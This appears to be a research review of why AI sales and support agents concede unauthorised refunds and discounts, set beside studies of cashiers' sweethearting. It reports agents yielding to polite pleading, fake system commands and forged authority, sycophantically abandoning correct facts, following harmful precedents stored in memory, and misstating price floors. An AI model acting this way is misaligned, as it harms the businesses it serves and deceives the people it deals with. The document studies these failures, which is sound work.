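Retail agents did much better than airline agents. The team had added a rule that the agent must check a customer's secret token before touching an order. GPT-4o broke this rule in 2.5% of attempts and Qwen2.5 in 31.7%. The checking tool always reported that the token was invalid, so an agent could break the rule only by skipping the tool or ignoring its result. The airline rules depended on fares, insurance and reasons for cancelling, which gave CRAFT more opportunities to use a false story.

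CRAFT's customer has the seller's full policy, which makes the test harsher than ordinary trade in that respect. Many companies publish their refund rules, but few shoppers will have read that much.

### Polite requests to a newer model

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 support agents for an invented airline. Six AI models each built six versions of the agent from more than 10,000 company documents. The designs differed, but every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. After each conversation, a program checked the company's records to determine whether money had gone out, so no AI judge was needed.

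When one customer's message imitated a system command and demanded a $500 travel credit, none of the agents paid it. Other customers asked politely, one for a waiver of a 72-hour cancellation rule and another for a family exception on a booking they had no authority over. In cases like these, roughly nine in ten agents paid money the customer wasn't owed, even when the agents had the rule that forbade it.

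This is strong evidence that ordinary pleading still works on a recent model, but it covers very few situations. The 90% comes from variants of one model facing a few difficult cases, with no repeat runs, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol grants nine in ten improper requests. The builders had also left the refund and credit tools unguarded, so nothing outside the model checked whether a customer qualified. Most of the few agents that refused worked through a checklist of conditions before paying.

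Agents also caused losses by acting too quickly. Some customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message, but many agents had already made the payment by then. Agents resolved these customers' tickets less than half as often as those of ordinary, cooperative customers.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including still newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 132 customer-service cases with written policies. Scores ranged from 22.7 out of 100 for MiniMax M3 to 94.2 for Gemini 3.8. These scores can't be converted into concession rates, because models lost marks for many other reasons. In one case, 17 models correctly restored a customer's service but failed because they then passed the customer to a manager when the policy said to close the case.

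The customer's behavior made a large difference in the same test. GPT-6 Astra handled 94.7% of cases correctly when customers doubted themselves, but only 72% when they asked for reasons. Some of those requests led to needless escalation. A failure rate measured with one kind of customer can therefore be far too low or too high for another.

### Reservation prices and the zone of agreement

Bargaining tests are easier to score than refund-policy tests because whether the seller broke its limit depends on a single number. A *reservation price* is the lowest price a seller will accept (its price floor) or the highest price a buyer will pay.

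Suppose the lamp shop won't sell its $100 lamp for less than $80, and a customer will pay up to $95. Any price from $80 to $95 suits both better than no sale. This range is the *zone of possible agreement*, and the $15 between its ends is the *surplus* they are bargaining over. At $90, the shop gets $10 of the surplus and the customer gets $5. If the customer would pay at most $75, there would be no zone, and the shop should turn down the sale.

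An agent that sells the lamp for $75 has gone below its price floor, which is an unauthorised concession. If it instead tells the customer it can go as low as $80, it has kept to its floor but will probably end up selling at $80. Selling at $81 after two friendly messages is also within the rules, but the shop loses almost all of the surplus.

### Selling below the floor

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models bargain over 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The models could exchange messages freely but had to make and accept offers through separate tools, so the software could always identify which prices were binding. For 400 of the products, there was a range of prices acceptable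 to both sides.

For those 400, every model broke its limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. The other 200 were harder because the only right answer was to walk away. In these, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, never sold below its floor. DeepSeek-V3 did so 0.6% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.9% and GPT-4.1 2.3%.

All of GPT-4.1's breaches came against one tough buyer, o3, and the same is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 sold below its floor in 11.5% of these negotiations when the buyer was o3, or 23 out of 200, and its overall rate of 2.3% is the same 23 breaches out of 1,000 negotiations. A shop could therefore test its agent on easy-going customers, find no breaches, and still lose money to a tougher one.

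These agents also had a lot of help from their instructions, which stated the floor, forbade any deal below it and told them to calculate their profit before each decision. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models with less protection in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, deliberately leaving out approval rules and cost checks. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-range models in 0.6% and flagship models in none.

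A model that never accepts a loss can still bargain badly. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagship models.

Several things could explain why agents keep to price floors so much better than to refund rules. A model can compare any offer with $80, whereas a refund policy has exceptions, and a customer can tell a story that seems to fit one. The bargaining agents were also explicitly allowed to walk away. None of the tests varied these conditions one at a time, so they can't show which matters most, although other experiments have looked at what makes agents break rules.

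### How models' concessions compare with people's

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people, using records of an earlier experiment in which people negotiated the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits.

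Four small OpenAI models then negotiated the same sale against copies of themselves, 100 times each. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum price, which left the whole surplus to the buyer. o4-mini settled at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions, but Shah and colleagues don't report a rate.

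They also measured rigidity with an index that is close to 1 when a negotiator makes its concessions in one short burst and close to 0 when it concedes steadily. Human sellers scored 0.72 and GPT-4o-mini 0.74, while the other models scored between 0.56 and 0.61. The index measures when a seller concedes, not how much, which is why GPT-4o-mini could score slightly higher than people even though it sold at its floor.

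GPT-4.1-nano erred in the other direction. In a second set of negotiations, the researchers varied how urgently each side needed a deal. The model usually got $235,000, the most the buyer could pay, even when its instructions described a seller who had to liquidate in a recession. There were no human results for these versions, and the buyer's instructions set a target of $225,000. If the first experiment used the same target, some buyers may have reached the seller's floor just by aiming for that target.

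In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), larger and newer models did better, but the study had no human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each bargained with copies of itself over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. When buyer and seller knew the same amount about each other's limits, the sellers got 43% to 60% of the surplus.

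When only the seller knew the other side's limit, its share fell to between 28% and 42%. When only the buyer knew, the seller's share rose to between 62% and 68%. Economic theory predicts the opposite, since knowing the other side's limit ought to help. The offers suggest that sellers who knew the limit did worse because they tended to start lower and still gave ground. A lamp seller who doesn't know that the customer's limit is $95, by contrast, may start well above it and then come down. Telling a sales agent what a customer can afford might therefore lead it to accept a lower price. However, the same model played both sides in every negotiation, and an older small model didn't show the effect.

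These sellers seldom disclosed their floor price honestly. Informed agents scored about 1 (misleading but technically true) on a scale from 0 (an outright lie) to 4 (complete openness). In one trial, Claude Opus 4.7 said its floor was about $1 higher than it really was. Training a small model for profit made it a stronger bargainer but less honest.

A seller that concedes quickly can still do well if it opens high enough. Bergemann and colleagues measured how much of the remaining gap between its price and its floor a seller gave up in each round. o3 gave up the most, 55%, but still kept 77% of the surplus because it opened at about three times its floor. That would mean asking $243 for the lamp, which a shop with a $100 price tag can't do. If the shop's agent started at $100 and conceded at the same rate, the price would drop to $89 after one round and about $84 after two.

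### Creep, simulated customers and refused claims

None of these tests measures concession creep. Zhang's test ends after one reply. In CRAFT, a customer has up to 30 turns to wear an agent down, but the agent doesn't remember earlier attempts, and CRAFT doesn't learn from its failures. Bargaining agents also start each negotiation with no memory of the last, so the tests include no one like the second lamp buyer, who knows that his neighbour paid $90. To measure creep, researchers would have to leave earlier concessions in the agent's notes and see whether later ones became larger or more common.

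The customers in these tests are themselves language models, or scripts. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes a checklist for catching simulated customers that reveal their own instructions, end the conversation before the agent has finished, or misstate the facts of their case. The checklist accepts as normal a customer who objects once to a refused refund and then gives up. Real shoppers may be much more stubborn, like the Journal's reporter, who sent over 140 messages, while many others would never argue at all. Deng and colleagues checked whether simulated conversations stuck to their assigned character and facts. About 96% passed, but they point out that this doesn't make the simulations equivalent to people.

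AI judges add another source of error. Zhang's two judges ranked the customers' techniques in the same order, but two models can make the same mistake, and each also scored its own replies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues checked their judge's honesty scores against a second model's. The overall order hardly changed, but the two judges differed on what counted as lying rather than misleading. The only human check was by a co-author and covered 20 trials. Software recorded the payments in Context2Agent Bench and the prices in the bargaining experiments, so those results don't depend on AI judges.

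An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score from both Zhang and CRAFT. Suppose 100 customers ask the lamp shop for a refund and 90 of them are entitled to one. An agent that turns away all 100 would score better on these measures than one that pays all 90 valid claims and one false one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) looks at the opposite failure by recording whether an agent pushes store credit and whether it tells the customer that a card refund is available. Context2Agent Bench also fails an agent that leaves out a required action, but its main scores combine this with every other kind of mistake, so they don't show how many valid refunds the agents refused.

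Most of the models in these tests are also out of date. CRAFT's agents ran on models from 2024, and the newest sellers in the bargaining experiments were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have overall service scores but no concession rates. The most recent test to measure directly whether agents give in used GPT-5.6 Sol, and polite customers usually got the money.

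## Why does an agent give way a little more each time?

The language model behind a sales agent usually stays the same from one customer to the next. If the agent gives away more in June than it did in May, the text the model receives or what customers have learned to ask for has probably changed. Concessions can grow within a conversation as the customer keeps pressing and the messages pile up. They can grow over one customer's visits if the software stores notes about that customer and feeds them back to the model. They can also grow from one customer to another, because the agent's general notes carry old concessions forward and shoppers tell each other what worked.

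According to the best evidence, models give in to persistent argument and copy bad examples from their stored records. Most of the experiments tested models on facts, formatting rules or purchasing rules, not discounts, so applying the results to a shop takes some inference.

### Training to please

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. One result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or please the person they are talking to at the expense of accuracy or instructions. After the first phase of its office shop, Anthropic speculated that Claude was "far too willing" to grant requests immediately because it had been trained as a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its account of the second phase, compares the agent's decisions to those of a friend who just wants to be nice. Andon Labs also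 attributes the problem to training models to be helpful. Both companies watched their agents closely, but neither tested this explanation with an experiment.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how well newer models resist a user who keeps arguing. They asked each model 100 questions that rested on a false belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of the belief and made a new argument in every message, for up to 25 turns. It also judged when the model had given in, defined as stating the false belief as true in its own words. A person who checked 100 of these verdicts agreed with 88.

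| Model | Gave in by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 65% |

These figures include between two and eight questions per model that the model got wrong before anyone argued. A five-turn test would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures. A test with fixed messages would have missed even more. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on only 20% of questions within five turns when the researchers used scripts from an earlier test, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), compared with 50% when the simulated user could adapt.

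When the models gave in, their reasoning often still contained the correct fact. This was true of 83% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures on these questions and half of Claude Sonnet 5's, counting only failures where the researchers could read the reasoning. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and planned a correction, but the reply left the correction out. A sales agent could likewise reason correctly that the rules forbid a discount and still grant it.

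The model's position weakened most often when the simulated user made an emotional appeal. This happened in 44% of those turns, compared with 20% for faulty logic and 22% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so some of the difference may come from timing.

The same models gave in less often when the user pushed a stereotype instead of a factual error, yielding on 20% to 62% of questions by turn 25. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models not to endorse stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches them to stand by a fact. If so, models may also be poor at defending a shop's discount rule, since developers have had less reason to train them to do it.

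The study can't show that training causes the problem. It tested a version of Olmo 3, a small open model, from before its chat training, but the main analysis excludes that version because it often repeated one fixed reply whatever the user wrote.

### The customer is there and the seller isn't

A customer can object, joke, plead and thank the agent, while the seller takes part only through instructions written in advance. *Project Vend*, Willison's blog post about Anthropic's shop, quotes some of these instructions. They told Claude that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The quoted passage doesn't mention discounts. When an employee asked for 10% off, the agent had only the general aim of making a profit to weigh against that specific request.

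Andon Labs found that its agents did better when an employee or a well-meaning customer reminded them of the profit goal and asked whether their plans were realistic. That fits the idea that the seller's absence matters, but a reminder also repeats the rule and interrupts the customer's run of requests, and either could explain the improvement.

Anthropic gave the seller a more permanent representative by appointing Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive. Discounts fell after the appointment, but Seymour Cash still approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of the same weaknesses. Adding a representative for the seller may therefore achieve little if it has the same tendency to please.

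### Rules fade in long conversations

To produce each word, a language model gives different weights to the pieces of text in its context window, a process called *attention*. The seller's instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so they make up a shrinking share of that text. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes three ways attention can go wrong: standing instructions lose influence, irrelevant chat crowds out what matters, and earlier mistakes distort later replies. Earlier mistakes are especially relevant here, because a discount the agent shouldn't have given ten messages ago is still in the transcript.

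In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' compliance with a rule fades when nobody argues against it. They gave eleven models a rule, such as not using any pronouns, at the start of a 50-turn conversation in which simulated users asked everyday questions. On average, compliance fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When the users added rules one at a time, up to three, it fell by 63%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven, lost no more than 12% with a single rule. Replacing an old rule with a new one brought compliance back to its starting level, though it then tended to fall faster than before.

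Fading can start early. Research from 2024, cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. Stronger models may resist it better. In a four-turn example in *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 kept to a word limit that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B broke on the second and third turns. After one reminder, Llama kept to the limit again.

A ban on discounts may fade less than a ban on pronouns, because every request for a discount brings the subject up again. The CRAFT airline tests suggest that fading is only part of the explanation, because repeating the relevant rules before each reply helped most but not all of the models.

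### Old exceptions in the agent's notes

Suppose the lamp shop's agent writes in its notes that it gave 10% off to a customer furnishing her first flat. When the next customer arrives, the model has a record of the discount, but not of whether the owner would have approved it.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do with such records. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions, the feedback on those actions and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, even though it harmed the user or the business. As an illustration, the paper describes a service agent that learns to connect refunds with good feedback and starts offering them unasked.

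Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined in *MemEvoBench* whether the problem grows as records build up. They wrote 108 questions in seven fields, including customer service, and gave the agent a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries. In one example, a customer signed for a delivery without checking it and later found that an accessory was missing. The agent generalised from full refunds for lost parcels and told the customer there were grounds for a full refund or a replacement.

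Each case ran for three rounds of similar questions, and the software added each answer to the memory before the next round. In a second version, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers. The table shows how often the agent gave the harmful answer, averaged over nine models.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user feedback | 76% | 78% | 75% |
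| Feedback that rewards shortcuts | 76% | 84% | 86% |

In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the harmful answer to 67% of questions with the memory and 27% without it. Adding the agent's own answers to the memory didn't raise the average rate of harmful answers over three rounds. The rate rose only when users rewarded the shortcuts. Shops are likely to produce that kind of feedback without meaning to, because customers thank the agent when they get a refund and complain when they don't. An agent that stores those reactions may come to treat refunds as good service.

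The researchers deliberately added the misleading entries, so the 76% doesn't show how often a real shop's notes would mislead its agent. Only 18 of the 108 questions concern customer service, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Stored examples can also make an agent too strict. One group of questions tests whether an agent that has read about dishonest customers will start refusing refunds automatically.

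Notes about a single customer can have a similar effect over that customer's visits. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) found that models generally became more agreeable when given context from two weeks of real conversations with 38 people. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the added text was invented and unrelated to the user, so familiarity isn't the whole explanation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and also found that they may increase sycophancy. Both studies measured agreement rather than money given away.

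### False facts and new goals

An agent often can't check what a customer tells it. The second lamp buyer's neighbour may have paid $90 or may not exist. If the agent believes a false story, sells at $90 and records the sale, it creates a real precedent for that price. The customers who posed as Andon Labs staff or forged board minutes went further and invented someone with the power to approve the price.

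Customers can also give the agent a new goal. During the Happy Hour at one of Andon Labs' machines, a customer asked the agent to put a trust score and a business score next to each customer's name, and it did. Ben, who had talked it into the free credit, scored ten out of ten on both. When the agent reported the results to Andon Labs, it listed the customers' loyalty and high ratings before the cost of the goods. Andon Labs thought the agent was much more focused on the scores than on profit. If that is right, one customer's request changed how the agent treated later customers. But no similar agent ran without the scores, so they may have reflected its generosity rather than caused it.

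### Wording, deadlines and what others got away with

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) studied a purchasing agent instead of a seller, but the agent faced a similar conflict, because following a rule cost money and the person in the chat often wanted the agent to break it. Twelve models played Penny, an office purchasing bot. Penny's instructions mentioned an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000, and an employee asked which of five suppliers to buy toner from. The two suppliers with the right environmental certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, while the other three charged between $2,800 and $3,100. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the penalty and the pressure on Penny, and ran each version 25 times.

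When the instructions stated that the regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions mentioned the regulation without ordering anyone to follow it, compliance ranged from 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Changing one verb also affected some models. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, always complied when the rule used "expects", but only 8% of the time when it used "recommends".

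Mentioning a penalty could backfire. Gemini 3 Flash always followed the firm version of the rule, but its compliance fell to 34% once the instructions added that a $2,400 fine was possible but unlikely. Okamoto and colleagues think some models treat a fine as a price. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest supplier overall, so risking an unlikely fine of the same amount looked like the better deal. A shop that tells its agent what each discount costs might have the same problem, because the agent could decide that a happy customer is worth $10.

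Urgency was the most effective pressure. With the softer wording and a small fine, when an employee needed the toner quickly, every model complied at most 9% of the time, and ten of the twelve never complied. Telling Penny to obey the law whatever the user asked brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%. But the certified suppliers needed at least a week to deliver, so the deadline also gave Penny a practical reason to break the rule.

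The researchers also told Penny what had happened elsewhere in the company. News that another office had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. News that another office had broken the rule and escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two models, by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok. The news of the escaped audit is the closest match to the lamp buyer mentioning his neighbour's price, and its effect suggests that such stories influence some agents much more than others.

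### Asking twenty times

Suppose each request for 10% off the lamp has a 5% chance of success, and earlier refusals make no difference. The chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a customer who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting the discount at least once. With twenty requests, the figure is about 64%. If each of *n* requests has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

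The agent in this example never becomes more generous. The owner would still see more discounts if customers asked more often, so it helps to count requests as well as concessions.

Real attempts aren't independent, and some kinds of dependence make persistence less effective than the formula predicts. For example, some requests will fail however often the customer repeats them. If half of all requests have a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have none, the average chance is still 5%, but twenty attempts succeed only 44% of the time.

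Refusing once can also make an agent more likely to refuse again. In a follow-up experiment, Okamoto and colleagues had a manager order Penny to change a choice that followed the rule. Running on DeepSeek V3.2, Penny kept to the rule in 25% of runs if nobody had pressured it before, but in 95% if it had already resisted an employee who cited a manager's wishes. Part of that gap may arise because the runs that resisted the employee were already more likely to resist.

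Other links work in the customer's favour. An agent that has made a concession may keep to it, just as it may keep to a refusal. When an employee asked Penny to double-check a choice that broke the rule, Kimi K2.5 corrected it 62% of the time if nobody had pushed for that choice, but only 20% if the employee had complained about the budget. Customers also learn from each refusal and try something different. Someone who has heard from a friend which story works may start with a much better chance than 5%.

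The conversations about false beliefs show both tendencies. Over the first four rounds of argument, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on about 6.5% of its remaining correct answers per turn. At that rate it would have given in on 80 of the 100 questions by turn 25, but it gave in on only 65, probably because it gave up its weakest answers first. Gemini 3.1 Pro became easier to persuade for a while, and its rate rose from about 15% per turn to 32% between turns 6 and 10. When the user argued for a stereotype, GPT-5.6 Terra never gave in during the first five turns, but gave in on 10 of the 100 questions in the next five. A short test can therefore make an agent look firmer or weaker than it will be over a long conversation.

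### Telling the causes apart

A seller could test whether past concessions lead the agent to make larger ones by randomly splitting conversations into two groups and clearing the agent's notes between customers in only one. If the stored concessions are the cause, the increase should largely stop in the group with cleared notes. If it continues there at the same pace, customers are probably telling each other what works, and their messages may start to repeat the same stories.

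Within a conversation, the test is to make the same request after different histories. Suppose simulated customers ask the lamp shop for 10% off, and the researchers vary only what came before:

| Before the request | Compare with | A higher success rate would point to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 messages about lamps and delivery times | no earlier messages | fading rules |
| 20 messages in which the customer argues for a discount | 20 messages about lamps and delivery times | pressure |
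| 20 messages about lamps, including one free delivery the rules forbid | the same messages without the free delivery | precedent |

Another way to test for fading is to repeat the rule just before the request. If the agent still gives in, it probably hadn't lost track of the rule.

Comparing an agent's results before and after a change is less reliable, because the customers may change too. Anthropic reports that better instructions helped stop Claudius from giving unwise discounts, but adds that its employees had begun to tire of asking for them.

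## Why do human cashiers give goods away to customers?

Cashiers give goods away to do a friend a favour, to earn tips or favours in return, to be liked, and sometimes because they think the customer deserves it. AI sales agents have no real counterpart to friendship or return favours, but they do have one to the wish to please. Cases where workers bend a rule for a stranger may therefore teach sellers more about AI agents than cases where cashiers give goods to friends.

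### How cashiers do it

In the simplest form of sweethearting, the cashier puts an item in the bag without scanning it. A more careful cashier scans something cheaper instead. Security Magazine describes cashiers who tape the barcode from a pack of gum to one hand and cover the barcode on a filet mignon with a thumb, so that a friend pays 25 cents for $15 of meat. Cashiers can also lend a friend their staff discount, or ring up a sale and cancel it after the friend has paid.

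Suppose a clerk at the lamp shop wants to help a friend who has come in for a $100 lamp. The four methods leave different records:

| What the clerk does | What the friend pays | What the shop's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Bags the lamp without scanning it | $0 | No sale, and one lamp missing at the stocktake |
| Scans a $5 bulb instead | $5 | One bulb sold, one lamp missing and one bulb too many |
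| Uses her own 20% staff discount | $80 | A lamp sold for $80, and stock that matches |
| Takes $100, voids the sale and hands the money back | $0 | A cancelled sale, and one lamp missing |

An AI agent's unauthorised discount looks most like the borrowed staff discount.

Many items go unscanned by accident rather than as gifts to customers. In 2008 Big Y, a supermarket chain in Massachusetts and Connecticut, began testing software that watched its tills on video and flagged items the cashier hadn't scanned. Mark Gaudette, the chain's director of loss prevention, says in ASIS International's *New Solutions to Old Problems* (2009) that Big Y had assumed most of these losses were deliberate, but found a huge number of accidents. International Business Times' *U.S. retailers continue struggle with employee theft* reports that mistakes caused most of the employee-related losses in the test. Some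 were the till's fault, because it beeped at each scan but recorded nothing while a customer typed in a phone number to look up a loyalty card.

The deliberate giveaways surprised Gaudette too. Cashiers didn't always know the customer, so friendship can't be the whole explanation. They didn't favour expensive goods such as meat, and often they seemed to act because a supervisor had just walked away.

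### What employees admitted

Brady, Voorhees and Brusco (2012) published the first study devoted to sweethearting, *Service Sweethearting*. They surveyed 171 service employees and 610 of those employees' customers, so they could compare what employees said they had given away with what those customers thought of the firm.

A press release from Michigan State University, where Voorhees taught, reports that 67% of respondents had taken part in sweethearting in the previous two months. They worked or shopped in restaurants, hotels, car washes, tanning salons and other businesses, and the gifts ranged from hamburgers to cable television. The release concludes that nearly 70% of America's service employees give things away, but most of the nearly 800 people surveyed were customers. If the 67% refers to the employees, as the release implies, only about 115 employees had taken part.

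Employees whom researchers can match with several customers may also have more regulars than most, and so more people to favour. The survey is good evidence that sweethearting is common, but it can't establish a national rate. The 67% also doesn't show how much firms lose, because someone who gave away one hamburger counts the same as someone who gives away a meal every night.

Brady and colleagues found that features of the job, social motives and pay all encouraged sweethearting. Many employees hoped for better tips, or for a similar deal at the customer's workplace. For example, a waiter might leave drinks off the bill for a friend who works at a cinema, and later get into the cinema free.

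The survey linked some personal traits to less frequent sweethearting, as reported by employees themselves. The press release recommends asking job applicants about risk-taking, ethics and the need for social acceptance, so that employers can avoid hiring people likely to do it. That advice goes beyond the evidence, because the survey doesn't show that firms lose less if they screen applicants. Applicants also have good reason to hide weak ethics.

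Voorhees expected to find sweethearting in bars and restaurants, but was surprised by how common it was in retail, sports and recreation, and even insurance claims. Of these, claims handling is probably the most similar to the work of an AI agent that grants refunds, since the employee decides whether a customer's story justifies a payment.

### Loss figures that can't be traced

According to the same press release, employee theft costs American firms about $200 billion a year, and sweethearting accounts for 40% of that, which would be about $80 billion. The release cites only "previous research". The $200 billion figure dates back to at least May 1988, when a trade article, Lary's *Thievery on the Inside*, predicted that American businesses would lose more than that to employee theft that year. The article's abstract gives no method, and I found no earlier source. The figure is unlikely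 to be a measurement, because it stayed the same for more than two decades while prices and the economy grew.

Another set of figures comes from publicity for the StopLift software that Big Y tested. In April 2008 Retail IT Insights' *Loss Prevention* (2008) carried a press release stating that shop employees stole $20 billion of goods a year, two thirds of it through sweethearting. The $20 billion rounds up the $19.5 billion of employee theft that the *National Retail Security Survey* estimated for 2006, as the jewellery trade magazine JCK reported. The two-thirds share has no traceable source before the release. It would also be hard to measure, because an item that nobody scans leaves no data, as StopLift's chief executive explained in the same release.

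The release also mentioned "an almost 35% profit loss" across the supermarket industry. A year later, Chain Store Age's *The ‘Not-So-Sweet’ Side of Retail Loss* (2009) reported this as 35% of the industry's *losses*, a different quantity, and credited it to the National Retail Federation.

An older survey of supermarkets attributed 55% of shrink in 1999 to employee theft and 10% to sweethearting, according to Supermarket News. That makes sweethearting about 18% of employee theft, much lower than the 40% in the university's press release or the 67% in the software publicity. Applying these shares to the $19.5 billion for 2006 puts sweethearting losses between $3.5 billion and $13 billion a year.

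Estimates for all workplace fraud are even larger and no more reliable. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *The 2002 Wells Report* (2002), fraud examiners estimated that firms would lose 6% of revenue to fraud and abuse by their own staff. The report applied that percentage to America's gross domestic product to get a total of about $600 billion. The 6% is a professional guess, and gross domestic product isn't the same as business revenue.

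### Satisfaction scores that reward the leak

In Brady and colleagues' results from customers, sweethearting raised a firm's scores for satisfaction, loyalty and positive word of mouth by as much as 9%. A manager who saw only those scores would conclude that the firm was doing well.

Suppose two clerks at the lamp shop serve customers equally well and would each score 80 out of 100. One of them also gives things away, which would raise her score to about 87 at the top of the range that Brady and colleagues found. If the shop pays a bonus for any score above 85, she will get it for giving away stock, and the honest clerk will learn that giving stock away earns a bonus.

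Brady and colleagues found that sweethearting improved customers' opinion of the firm only by making them more satisfied with the employee who served them. Once they accounted for that satisfaction, sweethearting had no further effect, a result statisticians call *full mediation*. An owner who tolerates the giveaways because they please customers may therefore lose the extra loyalty if the shop later dismisses the employee to stop them.

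The customers' answers can't fully separate cause from effect, since employees may prefer to give things to people who already like them. Either way, employees who give goods away would tend to get high scores, so a bonus based on scores would go to the wrong people.

A seller faces the same risk if it judges an AI agent by the ratings customers leave after a chat. Suppose customers who get a discount rate the agent 5 out of 5 on average, and everyone else rates it 4. If one customer in ten gets a discount, the average is 4.1. If half of them do, the average rises to 4.5, even though the agent is no better at explaining the products. A developer who tests two sets of instructions and keeps the one with the higher rating could easily choose the one that gives more away.

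The seller can reduce this problem by comparing ratings only among conversations in which the agent conceded nothing. That is harder with cashiers, because the shop often doesn't know which customers got something free. The comparison is still imperfect, because a firmer agent leaves more disappointed customers in that group.

### Bending rules for strangers

Some workers break rules to help customers who will never return the favor. Marketing researchers call this *customer-oriented deviance*. A sales assistant might give a refund without proof of purchase, alter a dress for free, or warn a customer that a garment is badly made.

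Leo and Russell-Bennett (2012) interviewed 22 frontline employees for *Investigating Customer-Oriented Deviance (COD) from a frontline employee's perspective* and found many reasons for bending rules for customers. Workers considered whether the customer's problem was legitimate and how well they knew the customer. Moral values, expected rewards and the wish to avoid a hassle also played a part. Leo and Russell-Bennett's *Developing a multidimensional scale of customer-oriented deviance (COD)* used data from 616 retail and hospitality workers and found that empathy, a taste for risk, freedom on the job and conflicting demands all predicted rule-bending.

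Evidence is mixed on whether employees bend rules to avoid arguments. An article in Inside FMCG (2019), an Australian trade publication, lists avoiding long arguments among the reasons. But QUT's *Bending the rules to help customers*, which describes a survey of 390 Australian fashion sales staff, reports that employees who wanted less conflict and emotional strain tended to keep to the rules. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that scripts and procedures give staff certainty and direction. A clerk who can point to a sign that reads "no refunds without a receipt" doesn't have to defend the refusal as her own choice. Employees who wanted to save time, by contrast, tended to bend the rules more.

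Colleagues' behaviour also matters. In a 2006 experiment by the management researcher Elizabeth Morrison, people read about situations at work and estimated how likely they were to break a rule to help the firm or its customers. They were more willing when colleagues in the situation had already done so, or when the job gave them more freedom. About 64% could also recall having broken a rule for such reasons themselves. Earlier exceptions seem to make later ones easier for people, as they do for models that find them in their notes.

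### When bending a rule pays

*Breaking rules for the right reasons* (Dahling, Chau and colleagues, 2012) describes Morrison's work and gives the example of a waiter who calms an upset customer with a free dessert. The restaurant's rules forbid it, but the customer may keep coming back, and that business could be worth far more than the dessert.

Suppose a customer returns to a lamp shop with a broken shade but no receipt, and the clerk gives him a new one that cost the shop $6. The shop earns $30 on each lamp, so the gift pays for itself if it raises the chance that he buys another lamp by more than 20 percentage points. The clerk sees his gratitude immediately, but nobody can tell whether he would have come back without the gift.

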